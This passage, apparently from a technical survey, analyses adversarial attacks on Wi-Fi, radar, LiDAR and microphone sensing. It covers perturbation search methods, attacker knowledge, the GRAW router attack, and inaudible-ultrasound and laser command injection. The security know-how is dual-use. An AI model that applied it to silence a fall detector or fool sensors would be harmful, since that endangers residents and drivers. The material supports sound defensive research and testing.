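The search method made a large difference. In a smaller test with five people, the method adapted from Carlini and Wagner reached the chosen activity 93.45 percent of the time. The fast gradient sign method is cruder and normally takes a single step in the direction that changes the loss fastest. It succeeded 64.08 percent of the time on average, but 99.5 percent when the target was "squat". A low targeted success rate may therefore reflect a weak search method more than a robust model, and an attack can reach one target almost every time even when its average over all targets is much lower.

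### What chance level should a targeted attack beat?

Li and colleagues also tried their perturbations on models that the attacker did not know. The targeted attack succeeded 65.98 percent of the time against a network trained on other people's movements, and 49.05 percent against a network with two convolutional layers instead of three. The rate was lower against quite different designs, at 27.17 percent for an LSTM and 20.01 percent for a Transformer.

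They compare these figures with a random guess, which they put at 18 percent, although one in six is nearer 17. A perturbation that only scrambled the CSI could produce the chosen label more often than that. If it made the model wrong every time and the errors fell evenly on the five other activities, the chosen label would come up in 20 percent of cases. The Transformer result is therefore not evidence that the attacker controlled the output or that the Transformer was safe, because a model that gave a random wrong answer every time would produce the same figure. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the untargeted rate on the same samples, which Li and colleagues do not report for the unknown models.

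### When there are only two answers

The fall detector has only two possible answers, so the two formulas are equivalent for any one window of CSI. If p is the probability the model assigns to a fall, the untargeted attacker raises −ln p and the targeted attacker lowers −ln(1 − p), and both do so by lowering p.

For a fall detector, the direction of the error matters. An attacker who wants the detector to miss falls needs different perturbations from one who wants false alarms, and causes different harm, but overall accuracy hides both. A week contains 120,960 five-second windows. If the resident falls once, within a single window, a detector that an attacker has completely silenced is still right about the other 120,959. An attacker who turns one quiet window in a thousand into an alarm leaves accuracy at about 99.9 percent, but the family gets about 120 false alarms a week. Tests of such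 a detector should therefore report missed falls and false alarms separately.

### Detectors and measurements

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks comes from classifiers, which give one label per input. An object detector returns a list. For each object it reports a label, a position and a confidence, and the system ignores entries whose confidence is too low. An attacker may want to do any of four things to that list:

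- Hide an object, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian.
- Invent one where the road is empty.
- Move one, so that it appears in another lane or further away.
- Relabel one, for example turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign.

Only relabelling divides neatly into targeted and untargeted versions. An attacker who hides a pedestrian wants a specific result, but there is no label t whose probability they could raise. They have to lower the confidence of every entry that would reveal the pedestrian, and many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for one object. An attacker who makes the detector report an object that isn't there needs only one entry to pass the threshold. "Any error" is a poor objective for attacking a detector because it includes harmless errors, such as a box that shifts by two pixels.

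Other sensing systems return a number, such as a distance or a breathing rate, or a set of coordinates. Statisticians call this regression. Nearly any perturbation changes the number a little, so an untargeted attack needs a tolerance κ before it means anything. With h(x) for the system's estimate and y for the true value, the objectives become:

untargeted: |h(x + δ) − y| > κ

targeted: |h(x + δ) − (y + Δ)| ≤ κ

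Δ is the offset the attacker wants, with a size and a direction. If a car is 20 metres behind a lorry, an offset of +10 metres may make it brake too late, while −10 metres may make it brake for no reason. For a position in a room, Δ is an arrow on the floor plan.

Researchers do not always report how far an attack shifts the output. Cao and colleagues built one perturbation to disturb many kinds of Wi-Fi sensing at once, and reported accuracy losses of 79.6 percent for activity recognition, 65.2 percent for breathing, 68.3 percent for user authentication and 78.4 percent for indoor localisation. Readers can't tell from the localisation figure whether the system placed people one metre away or in the wrong room. The attack could hardly have been targeted, because a gesture, a breathing rate and a position share no label that the attacker could choose.

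Kortz and colleagues attacked breathing monitors that use the channel reports Wi-Fi devices send each other unencrypted. The attacker recorded the reports while a person breathed ten times a minute, then used a programmable reflector to make a device produce similar reports. Three published estimators measured the fake breathing at 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute. The attacker closely controlled the estimated rate, but Kortz and colleagues tested only one rate, and the attacker first needs a recording of the breathing they want to fake.

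### Integrity, availability and privacy

Vassilev and colleagues classify adversarial examples as attacks on integrity, whether or not the attacker wants a particular output. That makes sense for a single wrong answer, but a monitor that is wrong nine times in ten is useless even if it keeps producing answers. Li and colleagues describe the purpose of their untargeted attack as disabling the sensing system, which sounds like an attack on availability, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes note that injected signals can deny people the use of a sensing system.

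If a Wi-Fi authentication system opens a door only for residents it recognises, an untargeted error may lock a resident out, but a burglar needs a targeted attack that makes the system identify them as a resident. The 83.83 percent that Li and colleagues achieved over the air is for this more dangerous, targeted kind of error. However, their network had to choose among enrolled people, whereas a real lock could presumably also classify someone as a stranger.

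Attacks on privacy have no place in either formula, because somebody who only wants information has no need to change anybody's output.

How to classify a jamming attack depends on what the system does when its input disappears. Jamming is an attack on availability when it leaves the sensor without a usable measurement and the system reports the failure. But if a burglar alarm treats a missing signal as "no movement", jamming produces the output a burglar would want, and the attacker needs no adversarial example or knowledge of the model. The same jamming would set off an alarm designed to sound when it loses its signal.

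### How closely must a fake event match a real one?

An attacker who wants the output "fall" can get it in more than one way, and Kortz and colleagues define three levels of success. In the chain from event to answer, X̃ is the event that the attacker wants the system to infer, M(X̃) is the measurement that a real occurrence would produce, and M(c) is the measurement that the attacker produces with a setting c of the reflector. In increasing order of strength, the levels are:

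- Inference: g(Φ(M(c))) = g(Φ(M(X̃))). The system gives the same answer as for the real event.
- Features: Φ(M(c)) ≈ Φ(M(X̃)). The quantities that the software extracts, such as speeds of movement, also match.
- Measurement: D(M(c), M(X̃)) ≤ κ. The recorded numbers themselves match, where D is a distance and κ a tolerance based on the sensor's noise.

At the inference level, a fake succeeds if the system gives it the same answer as the real event, even if that answer is wrong. For example, if the detector mistakes a particular real fall for a walk, a fake of that fall succeeds when the detector answers "walk".

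Ordinary adversarial examples aim only at the inference level. The measurement stays close to what the actual event would produce, and the attacker exploits a weakness in g that a better model could in principle remove. A fake that succeeds at the measurement level would deceive even an ideal model, because the model receives the same measurement that the imitated event would have produced.

Kortz and colleagues use an earlier attack, RISiren, to illustrate the feature level. RISiren switches a reflector between two settings to imitate the frequency shifts that a moving body causes. This can fool a classifier that relies on those shifts, but it leaves a rectangular pattern in the raw channel that natural movement does not produce. A defender would miss the attack by checking only the extracted features, but would have a good chance of catching it by checking the raw channel.

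Their own attack aims at the measurement level, and they tested how often it succeeded at the inference level with a classifier for five activities: clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. They assume that nothing else moves during the attack, so no activity is taking place. The classifier has no label for an empty room, so any answer it gives is false and an untargeted attack would succeed by default. Only the targeted success rate therefore shows how well the attack works, and it would be 20 percent by chance.

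The classifier recognised 92.0 percent of genuine recordings. When the attacker used an extra antenna in the room, 58.0 percent of the fakes received the intended label, compared with 90.7 percent of the attacker's own recordings of real movements. When the attacker instead prepared the attack in a replica of the room, these figures were 34.0 and 46.7 percent. Kortz and colleagues also shuffled the fakes in time, which destroys the movement but keeps the distribution of signal strengths. The fakes' success rate then fell to 19.3 percent with the antenna and 20.7 percent with the replica, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the right strength would have worked as well. The replica result is uncertain, however, because its standard deviation was 13.4 points over five rounds of testing.

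The wrong answers clustered on clapping and walking. Kortz and colleagues think small errors from packet to packet look like fast movement and mask slow activities such as sitting down. Getting the output "walking" is therefore easier for an attacker than the average suggests.

At the measurement level, the fakes from the replica matched only at the best frequencies, so the attack sometimes got the intended answer without a full match. The tolerance κ depends on the victim's equipment. Kortz and colleagues set κ so that a check for fakes would wrongly reject 1 percent of genuine repeat measurements. With a precise sensor, κ is small and the attacker has to reproduce the channel almost exactly. When Kortz and colleagues added noise to the victim's measurements, the share of successful fakes rose towards 100 percent, so cheap, noisy sensors are easier to fool.

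## What must the attacker know?

How an attacker searches for a perturbation that achieves their objective depends on what they know. A white-box attacker can run the model on their own computer, while a black-box attacker must learn from the system's outputs or develop the attack on a substitute model. A gray-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters.

All three labels describe what the attacker knows about the model. But a sensing system also has settings outside the model, such as how many seconds of signal it processes at a time. An attacker with a perfect copy of the network can fail without knowing these settings.

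### Four ways to search

With the model in hand, an attacker can calculate the gradient, ∇ₓL. This is a list with one number for each entry of the input x, giving how fast the loss L rises as that entry rises. The fast gradient sign method then sets

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

so every entry moves by the full ℓ∞ budget ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. Stronger methods take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and trim the total change back to the budget.

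Shankar and Chakraborty, in *Practical Defense Against Adversarial WiFi Sensing*, use a linear model to illustrate how these small changes add up. The model's score is a weighted sum w·x, so adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. If each weight for the fall detector's 56,250 entries is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.01, an attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight moves the score by 5.6. Picking the signs at random typically moves it by about 0.02, some 240 times less. A white-box attacker knows the signs of the weights, while attackers without the model have to estimate or guess them.

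An attacker who knows all of a model's parameters may still lack a usable gradient. *WiAdv* (2022), an attack on Wi-Fi gesture recognition, faced this problem because most of the processing before the neural network is not differentiable. For instance, if a step keeps only the strongest reflection, small changes to the weaker ones have no effect until one of them becomes the strongest, and then the output jumps. The attacker has to replace such a step with a smooth approximation or search without gradients. A tester who runs only a plain gradient attack may see it fail and wrongly conclude that the system is robust.

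Attackers who lack the model may still be able to submit inputs and read the answers. If the answers include probabilities, they can estimate the gradient one entry at a time, by raising and lowering that entry a little and comparing the losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ is an input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This estimate takes two queries per entry, or 112,500 for one gradient of the fall detector. Attackers can use far fewer queries if they change many entries at once in random patterns, but the estimate is then rougher.

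If the system returns only a label, most small changes to the input don't change the label, so the attacker learns nothing from them. The attacker therefore looks for the border where the label changes. They take a recording of a fall and a recording that the model already labels "no fall", blend the two, and see which label the blend gets. Ten such tests, each halving the remaining interval, locate the border to within a thousandth of the distance between the recordings. From there the attacker tries small steps along the border, keeps those that still give "no fall", and moves a little closer to the real fall each time. They end up with an input that is nearly identical to the fall but is labeled "no fall".

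The fourth method, transfer, needs no answers from the target. The attacker collects data for the same task, trains a surrogate model, calculates a perturbation from the surrogate's gradients and uses it on the target. This can work because models that learn the same task often rely on the same features of the signal. *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* expects transferred perturbations to do worse than white-box ones, which is the usual finding.

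However, attackers who know little about a model can do nearly as well as those with full knowledge of it. *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers with progressively less knowledge on two public collections of Wi-Fi recordings. White-box attackers succeeded up to 97 percent of the time when any misclassification counted, and up to 82 percent when the model had to output a gesture they had chosen. Attackers who knew only which gestures the model could recognise trained a surrogate model on their own data and reached 95.6 percent at best, using a universal perturbation.

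Yin and colleagues then withheld even the list of gestures from the attacker. Their attacker eavesdrops on the sensing signals, uses a clustering algorithm to group similar recordings, and trains a surrogate to tell the groups apart without knowing what any of them means. This attacker still succeeded 80 percent of the time on average. The other figures are peaks, so losing the labels may reduce the success rate by less than a direct comparison suggests. Keeping a sensor's purpose secret would therefore give a manufacturer little protection against such an attacker. But all of these attackers could add their perturbation directly to the model's input and knew its size. Yin and colleagues deliberately chose these conditions as the worst case.

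### Why a deployed sensor is hard to query

An attacker can send the same file to a picture-labelling web service thousands of times, changing one pixel each time, and get each answer in a fraction of a second. The neighbour in the next flat can't test the fall detector this way, because its alarms go to the resident's family.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls a machine-learning system "invisible" when the people who interact with it cannot readily see how it operates. They may not know whether the system reacted, when, or why. Any feedback may arrive late and may have passed through other systems or a human reviewer first. The paper's examples come from computer networks, but the description fits a fall detector well. The neighbour might hear a telephone ring or see an ambulance, but would still not know which of the evening's transmissions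 had caused it.

The attack would also take too long, because the detector examines five seconds of signal at a time and 112,500 separate queries would take six and a half days. The results would be useless anyway, because the method compares the detector's outputs for inputs that differ in only one entry. The resident would have to fall in exactly the same way 112,500 times, in a room where nothing else had moved. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces this problem but requires even more of them.

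Experiments on a live system also leave traces. A failed attempt to suppress an alarm sets it off, and repeated false alarms may lead the family to call an engineer. By contrast, an attacker who sends a file to a web service loses almost nothing if the service classifies it correctly.

An attacker who buys the same detector as the victim can query it at home, unobserved, and perhaps extract the model from its memory. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps by Sun and co-authors, who found that 41 percent of the apps with machine-learning models left those models unprotected. Li and colleagues similarly justify their white-box setting by noting that many Wi-Fi sensing systems build on pre-trained models that anybody can download. However, the room affects every measurement in radio sensing, and buying the same product does not reproduce the victim's room.

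### What a sensing system adds to the list

To use a perturbation calculated for one stretch of signal, an attacker must know how the target divides its signal into stretches. Kim and colleagues separate this into the input window (which CSI values enter the model together), the time that window covers, and the sampling rate. These settings vary among the published activity recognisers on which they tested their attack. Some take 1.6 seconds of CSI, some take two, and one accepts recordings of any length. The sampling rates range from 100 to 1,000 measurements a second.

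A wrong guess can ruin an attack. In the fall detector's grid of 625 time steps, the descent occupies 40 to 60 steps. Suppose the neighbour's perturbation works by disguising the descent, but the neighbour transmits it a second late. One second is 125 steps, so the perturbation arrives when the resident is already on the floor and the signal has gone quiet.

The attacker also needs to know something about the radio channel. Cao and colleagues write the CSI that the victim measures during an attack as

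H + Hₐ·Hδ

where H is the channel from the legitimate transmitter, Hδ is the change the attacker intends, and Hₐ is the channel from the attacker's own transmitter to the victim. So the room reshapes the perturbation on its way, and a sender who does not know Hₐ cannot correct for this in advance. Their attacker gets no timing or channel information from the victim's devices and knows only what is public, such as the frequency band and the way Wi-Fi encodes data. To compensate, they searched for a perturbation that survives many possible distortions. (Movement in the room also makes any measurement of the channel go out of date within milliseconds.)

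Kim and colleagues compare seven attacks on activity recognition by what the attacker must know about the target. The two earliest, AAEN and ADG, interfere with the recogniser's training. *WiCAM*, by Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), alters channel state information (CSI) in selected places. Xie and colleagues' universal perturbation, originally for radar, is also digital. The other three act from outside the target device. One of them, IS-WARS, disturbs Wi-Fi with signals from ZigBee, a low-power radio standard for household gadgets.

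| Attack | Route | Classifier | Input window | Time covered | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAEN, ADG | Digital | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| WiCAM | Digital | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Xie and colleagues | Digital | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| IS-WARS | Remote | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Li and colleagues | Remote | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
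| GRAW, by Kim and colleagues | Remote | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The row for Li and colleagues' attack is the most informative. Their attacker can train a surrogate instead of using the target's classifier, so the attack is black-box by most definitions. It still depends on three settings that no definition of black-box includes.

### GRAW, an attack with almost no knowledge of the target

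GRAW runs on the home router mentioned earlier, which protects residents from a device that monitors their activities without consent. Like Li and colleagues' attack, it alters the preambles that the router sends.

Kim and colleagues first train a surrogate, a recurrent neural network of a type common in Wi-Fi sensing, on recordings of the activities they want to conceal. The surrogate averages 93 percent accuracy. They then use a gradient method on it to compute a reference perturbation for each recording.

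These references cannot be used in a live attack, because each one depends on the whole recording and the router has only the CSI it has measured so far. Before the attack begins, Kim and colleagues therefore train a second network, the generator, to produce the next piece of perturbation from only the last few CSI estimates. They use imitation learning because reinforcement learning, in which software improves by collecting rewards, would need the spying device's errors as its reward, and the router has no access to them. A third network, the discriminator, receives pairs of recent CSI and perturbation and learns to distinguish the references from the generator's output, while the generator learns to produce output that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the references.

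A receiver with several antennas estimates several channels from one preamble, so the router cannot alter each estimate independently. Before the router transmits, GRAW therefore picks the single alteration that comes closest to all the intended ones. It also scales the perturbation to keep its average strength under a set limit.

This design works even when the attacker does not know which window of the signal the target will examine. Methods that use a whole recording put most of the perturbation's power into the few moments that matter most to the surrogate, so they fail against a target that examines other moments. The generator receives only the recent past of the signal and cannot single out such moments, so it spreads its power fairly evenly over time. The target's window therefore contains some perturbation wherever it begins.

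Kim and colleagues tested GRAW on seven models, using three datasets recorded in five environments. Two of the datasets were public, and they recorded the third with six volunteers. One target model had the same design as the surrogate. The others included a Transformer, networks built for images, and a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees and has no gradient. GRAW was the only remote attack that reduced every model's accuracy to that of random guessing. At equal strength, its success rate was up to 76.7 percent higher than those of the other methods tested. Digital attacks achieved the same results with a perturbation at most 1.9 dB weaker.

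They define the success rate differently from most of the field, as the relative loss of accuracy:

ASR = (A₀ − A) / A₀

where A₀ is the model's accuracy without the attack and A its accuracy under attack. That matters for the over-the-air result. In a live test with programmable radios, GRAW achieved a success rate above 50 percent at a PSR of −4 dB, while 99.7 percent of packets arrived. If the recogniser was right 95 percent of the time without the attack, a rate of 50 percent would leave it right 47.5 percent of the time. With five activities, chance is 20 percent. At this strength GRAW had made the spying device unreliable and had not blinded it. Reducing it to guesswork took −2 dB, and at −3 dB packet delivery had already slipped to 96.3 percent. Kim and colleagues found that delivery stayed reliable at higher strengths when the antennas all carried the same data, which sacrifices speed.

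Kim and colleagues describe GRAW as "zero-knowledge", which is fair for the settings in the table, but the router still has a good deal of other information. It knows which activities the target recognises, whereas Yin and colleagues' least informed attacker does not. The surrogate and its targets were trained on the same three datasets, so they shared largely the same people, rooms and equipment. In one set of tests, Kim and colleagues did separate the environments, training the surrogate in rooms where an obstacle blocked the direct path and attacking a recogniser where the path was clear. GRAW still reached a 75 percent success rate at −3 dB. The residents also tell the router when they want protection. Most importantly, the router is one end of the radio link. A radio channel is the same in both directions, so the router can use incoming packets to measure how the channel will affect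 its outgoing signal. A neighbour in the next flat does not have this measurement and would need something like the extra antenna or replica room that Kortz and colleagues gave their attacker.

Kim and colleagues call the router the "adversary", although it works for the people in the house. Shankar and Chakraborty instead call the eavesdropper the attacker and the perturbation the defence. In Li and colleagues' scenario, a criminal installs malicious firmware on a router so that it alters preambles in much the same way as GRAW. Two threat models can therefore have the same objective, knowledge and access but opposite motives.

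An attack used with good motives can still do harm. At −3 dB, GRAW cut one recogniser's accuracy on falls nearly to zero, while accuracy on running dropped far less. A household that used GRAW against a spying television could easily disable its own fall detector. Kim and colleagues leave homes with both wanted and unwanted sensors to future work.

### Is WiCAM a black-box attack?

Han and colleagues class WiCAM as black-box, but Kim and colleagues list the target's classifier and input window among its requirements. Shankar and Chakraborty group WiCAM with methods "often referred to as white-box attacks", which they say assume full access to the model's internals.

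The papers agree more on how WiCAM works than on how to label it. Han and colleagues explain that it calculates perturbations from a "ghost" neural network that stands in for the target. Kim and colleagues also mention a surrogate when they describe the version they used for comparison. The surrogate identifies the subcarriers and moments that matter most, and the attack changes the CSI only there. The attacker then needs access to the target's input to insert the altered CSI.

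Han and colleagues classify the attack by where its gradients come from. WiCAM's come from a substitute model, so they are right to call it black-box on that definition. Kim and colleagues ask what an attacker would need to carry it out, and they are right that WiCAM needs the input sequence. They also list the classifier as necessary, which is harder to defend given their own description of the attack. They do the same for IS-WARS and for Xie and colleagues' attack, both of which Han and colleagues mark as usable without the classifier. Shankar and Chakraborty seem to treat any method that uses gradients as white-box. They say that Li and colleagues' attack also requires access to the model, though they acknowledge that the paper includes some black-box results.

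A defender learns very little from the term "black-box" alone. Yin and colleagues' black-box attacker can write to the model's input but cannot read it. Cao and colleagues' attacker can do neither and has to transmit from elsewhere in the room, knowing everything about the surrogate models and nothing about the target. Shankar and Chakraborty's own method is black-box because it uses only the model's output. It cut the accuracy of an eavesdropper's localisation model from 98 to 17 percent, but its formula requires the probability that the model assigns to each of 100 positions, which an eavesdropper has no reason to send to the network it is spying on.

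Of these, only Cao and colleagues' attacker resembles the neighbour. To block Yin and colleagues' attacker, a manufacturer would protect the detector's software. To block Shankar and Chakraborty's, it would only need to withhold the probabilities. Neither measure would affect a transmitter next door.

### What real attackers have done

The attackers described so far have all been researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that criminals behave quite differently, and that in recorded real-world failures of machine-learning systems, the attackers mostly guessed or followed a rough rule of thumb.

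Facebook's spam defence, one of the cases Apruzzese and colleagues examine, has many parts, and a spammer cannot see most of them. Papers on evading spam filters usually assume a single classifier that reads a post and blocks or allows it, and a sender who can see the decision at once and try again. Apruzzese and colleagues also read all 88 papers on machine-learning attacks or defences that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89 percent evaluated only neural networks and 63 percent concerned images.

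People who build such systems have mostly been unconcerned about attacks. In 2020 Kumar and co-authors surveyed 28 companies. Most did not know how to respond to attacks on their models and worried chiefly about poisoned training data. When Grosse and co-authors asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, they generally replied, "Why do so?" Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave an economic reason the same year. He wrote that calculating an adversarial example is cheap, but building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious signature is expensive, and criminals already have many other methods that work.

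The cases that Vassilev and colleagues collected for NIST also suggest that an attacker may not need to know the model. For example, people tried masks and wigs on ID.me's face verification, which requires no such knowledge. In another case, 100 of the 4,600 web pages (about 2 percent) that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain turned out to be adversarial. Apruzzese and colleagues, who also studied a security company's phishing detector, report a lack of evidence for adversarial examples. Both can be true, because researchers disagree on whether a page that someone altered by hand to confuse a classifier counts as an adversarial example.

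Analysts looked at those 4,600 pages because the detector was unsure about them, so this evidence would miss any page that an attacker had successfully optimised to make the detector confidently wrong. Successful attacks on a fall detector are even harder to notice, because a suppressed alarm looks the same as an evening when nobody fell.

The evidence also comes from spam, phishing and identity fraud, where attackers want volume and drop a method that costs more than it earns. An attacker who wants one particular person's fall to go unnoticed, or one car to miss one stop sign, has different reasons for choosing a method. None of these cases involves Wi-Fi sensing, which few homes had until recently. For now, the neighbour is hypothetical, and an attacker is more likely to use a jammer or a pair of pliers.

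### Why assume more than attackers know today?

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out stronger attackers in future. The usual argument for testing against a white-box attacker is that secrets leak, and when one does, every copy of a product that depends on it can fail on the same day. Berlin's point about cost is weaker than it looks for the same reason, because only the first attacker has to do the engineering. Kim and colleagues, for example, have published GRAW's source code, and an AI agent that could adapt such code to a new target would lower the cost further.

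For a given input and budget, no black-box attack can do better than the best white-box attack, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge. A detector that withstands every perturbation within the budget therefore withstands them whatever the attacker knows. In practice, testers find only the best attack their search turns up, which may not be the best possible. Non-differentiable processing can even make a white-box search do worse than simply transferring an attack from another model, so a sound test tries both.

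A successful white-box attack does not show that anybody outside the laboratory could repeat it, and Apruzzese and colleagues are right that defences cost money which a company could spend on likelier threats. Much of the difficulty in judging how realistic an attack is comes from tests that assume the worst about both the attacker's knowledge and their access, as Yin and colleagues' does. A tester can separate the two. For the fall detector, the tester could give the attacker the model's parameters, window settings and sampling rate, but make them transmit from the next flat. If the attack succeeds, the tester can take away the parameters, then the window settings, and measure how much the detector's safety depends on keeping each secret.

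## Where does a digital attack end and a physical one begin?

If a tester only lets the attacker transmit from the next flat, the attack can't be digital, because the attacker can't edit the detector's data. Other cases are less clear. Researchers draw the line between digital and physical attacks in different places, and some attacks cross it.

### What the definitions ask

Kurakin and colleagues call an attack digital if the attacker directly chooses the numbers that enter the model, and physical if the attacker can reach the model only through its sensor. Han and colleagues distinguish digital attacks, which tamper with the input data, from physical ones, which tamper with the sensing process. Kim and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's location, contrasting digital attacks with "remote" ones, which come from outside the target device. They count AAEN and ADG as digital, although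 both interfere with training rather than with a live input.

These three definitions classify a doctored file the same way, and likewise a transmission from next door. Definitions written for cars and cameras differ on attacks on the sensor itself. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, separate "physical" attacks from "on-signal" ones and count a laser pointed at a camera as physical. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on driverless cars, reserves "physical-world" for changes to objects and surroundings and puts lasers, sound and radio interference in a separate "sensor" class. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of LiDAR attacks, defines a physical attack as one that alters the environment or the objects in the sensor's field of view, which fits a false laser pulse only loosely. Guesmi, Hanif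 and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, give the physical attacker control of the surroundings but not of the sensors or the data pipeline, so somebody who tampers with a sensor at the factory is neither a physical attacker nor a digital one.

The sensing chain gives a more useful test, which is to ask which link the attacker changes:

X —π→ Y —μ→ M —Φ→ z —g→ X̂

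The boundary is the moment the measurement M leaves the sensor. An attack is physical if M already differs at that point from what the sensor would have recorded without the attacker. It is digital if M is still clean at that point but the model receives different numbers. If the model receives the clean numbers and still gives the answer the attacker wants, the attacker has probably changed the model, for instance by corrupting its training data.

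The attacker's tools don't matter to this test. In Li and colleagues' scenario, a criminal installs malicious firmware on a router, so the attack begins with a computer break-in. But the victim is another device, which receives an altered radio signal and computes altered CSI from it, so the attack on that device is physical. Xiao and colleagues describe a similar possible "self-attack", in which a device's loudspeaker plays a malicious sound to its own microphone. Conversely, a burst of interference that flipped bits on the cable between a sensor and its computer would be a digital attack, even if the attacker never logged in to anything.

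### Along the chain

"Physical" covers a great deal of this chain, so a threat model should name the link as well.

An attacker can change the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a sign or an odd object on the road, and the sensor then records the altered scene accurately. Modas and colleagues describe an early example for LiDAR, in which a program used full knowledge of a detector to adjust an object's shape until the detector missed it 71 percent of the time. Without that knowledge, objects placed in a real environment seldom fooled the detector. By 2026 the type of attack used on each sensor was fairly settled. According to *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, attacks on cameras mostly change physical objects, while those on LiDAR and radar mostly interfere with the sensor.

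An attacker can also change how a signal travels without changing the event that produces it. A patterned film over a camera's lens would do this for light, and a programmable reflector does it for radio. The scene and the path are hard to separate with radio, because channel state information (CSI) describes only paths, and moving a wardrobe changes both.

False returns are the kind of signal the sensor is built to measure. A LiDAR calculates distance from an echo's round-trip time, t, using d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A false echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the true one therefore appears as a point 15 metres further away. Radar works on a similar principle. Han and colleagues report that Nallabolu and co-authors made two types of radar register walking and breathing that never happened, without synchronising their equipment with either radar.

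The sensor may also respond to signals it was never meant to measure, or someone may have altered its circuitry before it went into use.

To change a measurement after it has been digitized, an attacker needs access to software. WiCAM's changes to selected CSI values are an example. Modas and colleagues leave such attacks out of their survey because, they argue, anyone who can make them already has complete access to the system, which is a problem for ordinary computer security.

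The last entry point in this list is the training data, which the attacker has to tamper with before the model is trained. According to Han and colleagues' summary, Singha and co-authors swapped activity labels in the training data of a radar-based recogniser. Random swaps reduced overall accuracy the most, while swaps between similar movements were harder to notice.

| Link | Access needed | Equipment | Distance | Typical objective |
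|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or scene | Reach the object, or leave one nearby | Print, sticker or shaped object | Wherever the sensor can detect the object | Hide or relabel an object |
| Propagation path | Place something where the signal passes | Programmable reflector | Close to the sensing devices | Invent an event |
| Intended input | Aim a signal at the sensor | Transmitter that imitates echoes | Up to 10 m for false ultrasonic echoes sent to a reversing car | Invent, move or hide an object |
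| Unintended response | Aim a signal at the sensor, or reach its cables | Loudspeaker, laser or radio transmitter | From a few centimetres to tens of metres | Issue a command or blind the sensor |
| Circuitry | Design, manufacture or repair of the sensor | Small changes to a circuit, then a source for the trigger signal | Direct contact, then up to about 5 m in tests | Freeze or steer the reading |
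| Data after digitisation | Control of the software or the data link | Computer | Any, over a network | Any output |
| Training data | Contribute to the dataset or edit it | Computer | Any, before deployment | Plant a backdoor or reduce accuracy |

The distances come from demonstrations under very different conditions, so they give only a rough idea of where an attacker might stand. A defender can't assume that an attack from farther away would fail.

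### Signals a sensor was never meant to measure

A microphone is designed to turn audible sound into numbers. Xiao and colleagues call the intended relation between a physical signal and a measurement the in-band mapping, and they call any other route from one to the other out-of-band. They exclude false LiDAR pulses from their study because a LiDAR is designed to respond to laser light, which makes the pulses in-band.

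One classification divides out-of-band responses into two types. An out-of-range response comes from the right kind of signal at the wrong strength or frequency, such as ultrasound reaching a microphone. A cross-field response comes from the wrong kind of signal, such as light reaching a microphone.

Ultrasound works because amplifiers are slightly nonlinear. For an input x, the output is not just a₁x but roughly

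a₁x + a₂x²

Suppose the attacker plays an inaudible tone of frequency ω and makes its strength follow a recording of speech, m. The input is then x = (1 + m)·cos ωt, and its square is

x² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)²·cos 2ωt

The second part is still ultrasound, and the microphone's filter removes it. The first part multiplies out to ½ + m + ½m², which contains the speech m at ordinary audible frequencies. So the microphone records a spoken command, with some distortion, that nobody in the room hears. Xiao and colleagues class the attack as black-box because this nonlinearity is common to microphones and designers cannot eliminate it. The longest range they found was about 20 metres.

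Signals outside a sensor's working range can also distort its readings. A strong laser can push a camera's light sensor to its maximum, so that it records nothing useful. A signal that varies too fast for the sensor's sampling rate can appear as a slow one, an effect called aliasing. If a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second, a vibration of 1,010 cycles a second produces the same readings as one of 10 cycles a second.

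LightCommands, a laser attack on voice assistants, exploits a cross-field response, in which a microphone responds to light as it would to sound. The light warms parts of the microphone, which makes them move and produce an electrical signal. Xiao and colleagues generalise this with a seven-by-seven grid of energy conversions, such as light to heat and heat to motion. A sensor is vulnerable if a chain of these conversions leads from a signal the attacker can send to an electrical output. Xiao and colleagues give the maximum range of laser attacks on microphones as 25 metres, but Panoff and colleagues report 110 metres for LightCommands.

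Most out-of-band attacks are less convenient. Radio interference usually has to come from very close to the sensor, needs expensive and bulky equipment, and works only if the attacker knows which frequencies the sensor's wires pick up. Xiao and colleagues call such attacks white-box because they require this knowledge of the sensor, but an attacker can know everything about the sensor and nothing about the model that interprets its output.

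*GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) describes a borderline case between intended and unintended sensor responses. The attackers shone a projector into a camera from one side. A camera is meant to measure light, but this light reached the picture by bouncing between the lens elements, which produces the coloured blobs, or "ghosts", that photographers see when they shoot towards the sun. The attackers could project a pattern that made a ghost look like a road sign and place it over a real one. The camera's automatic exposure helped by darkening the rest of the scene.

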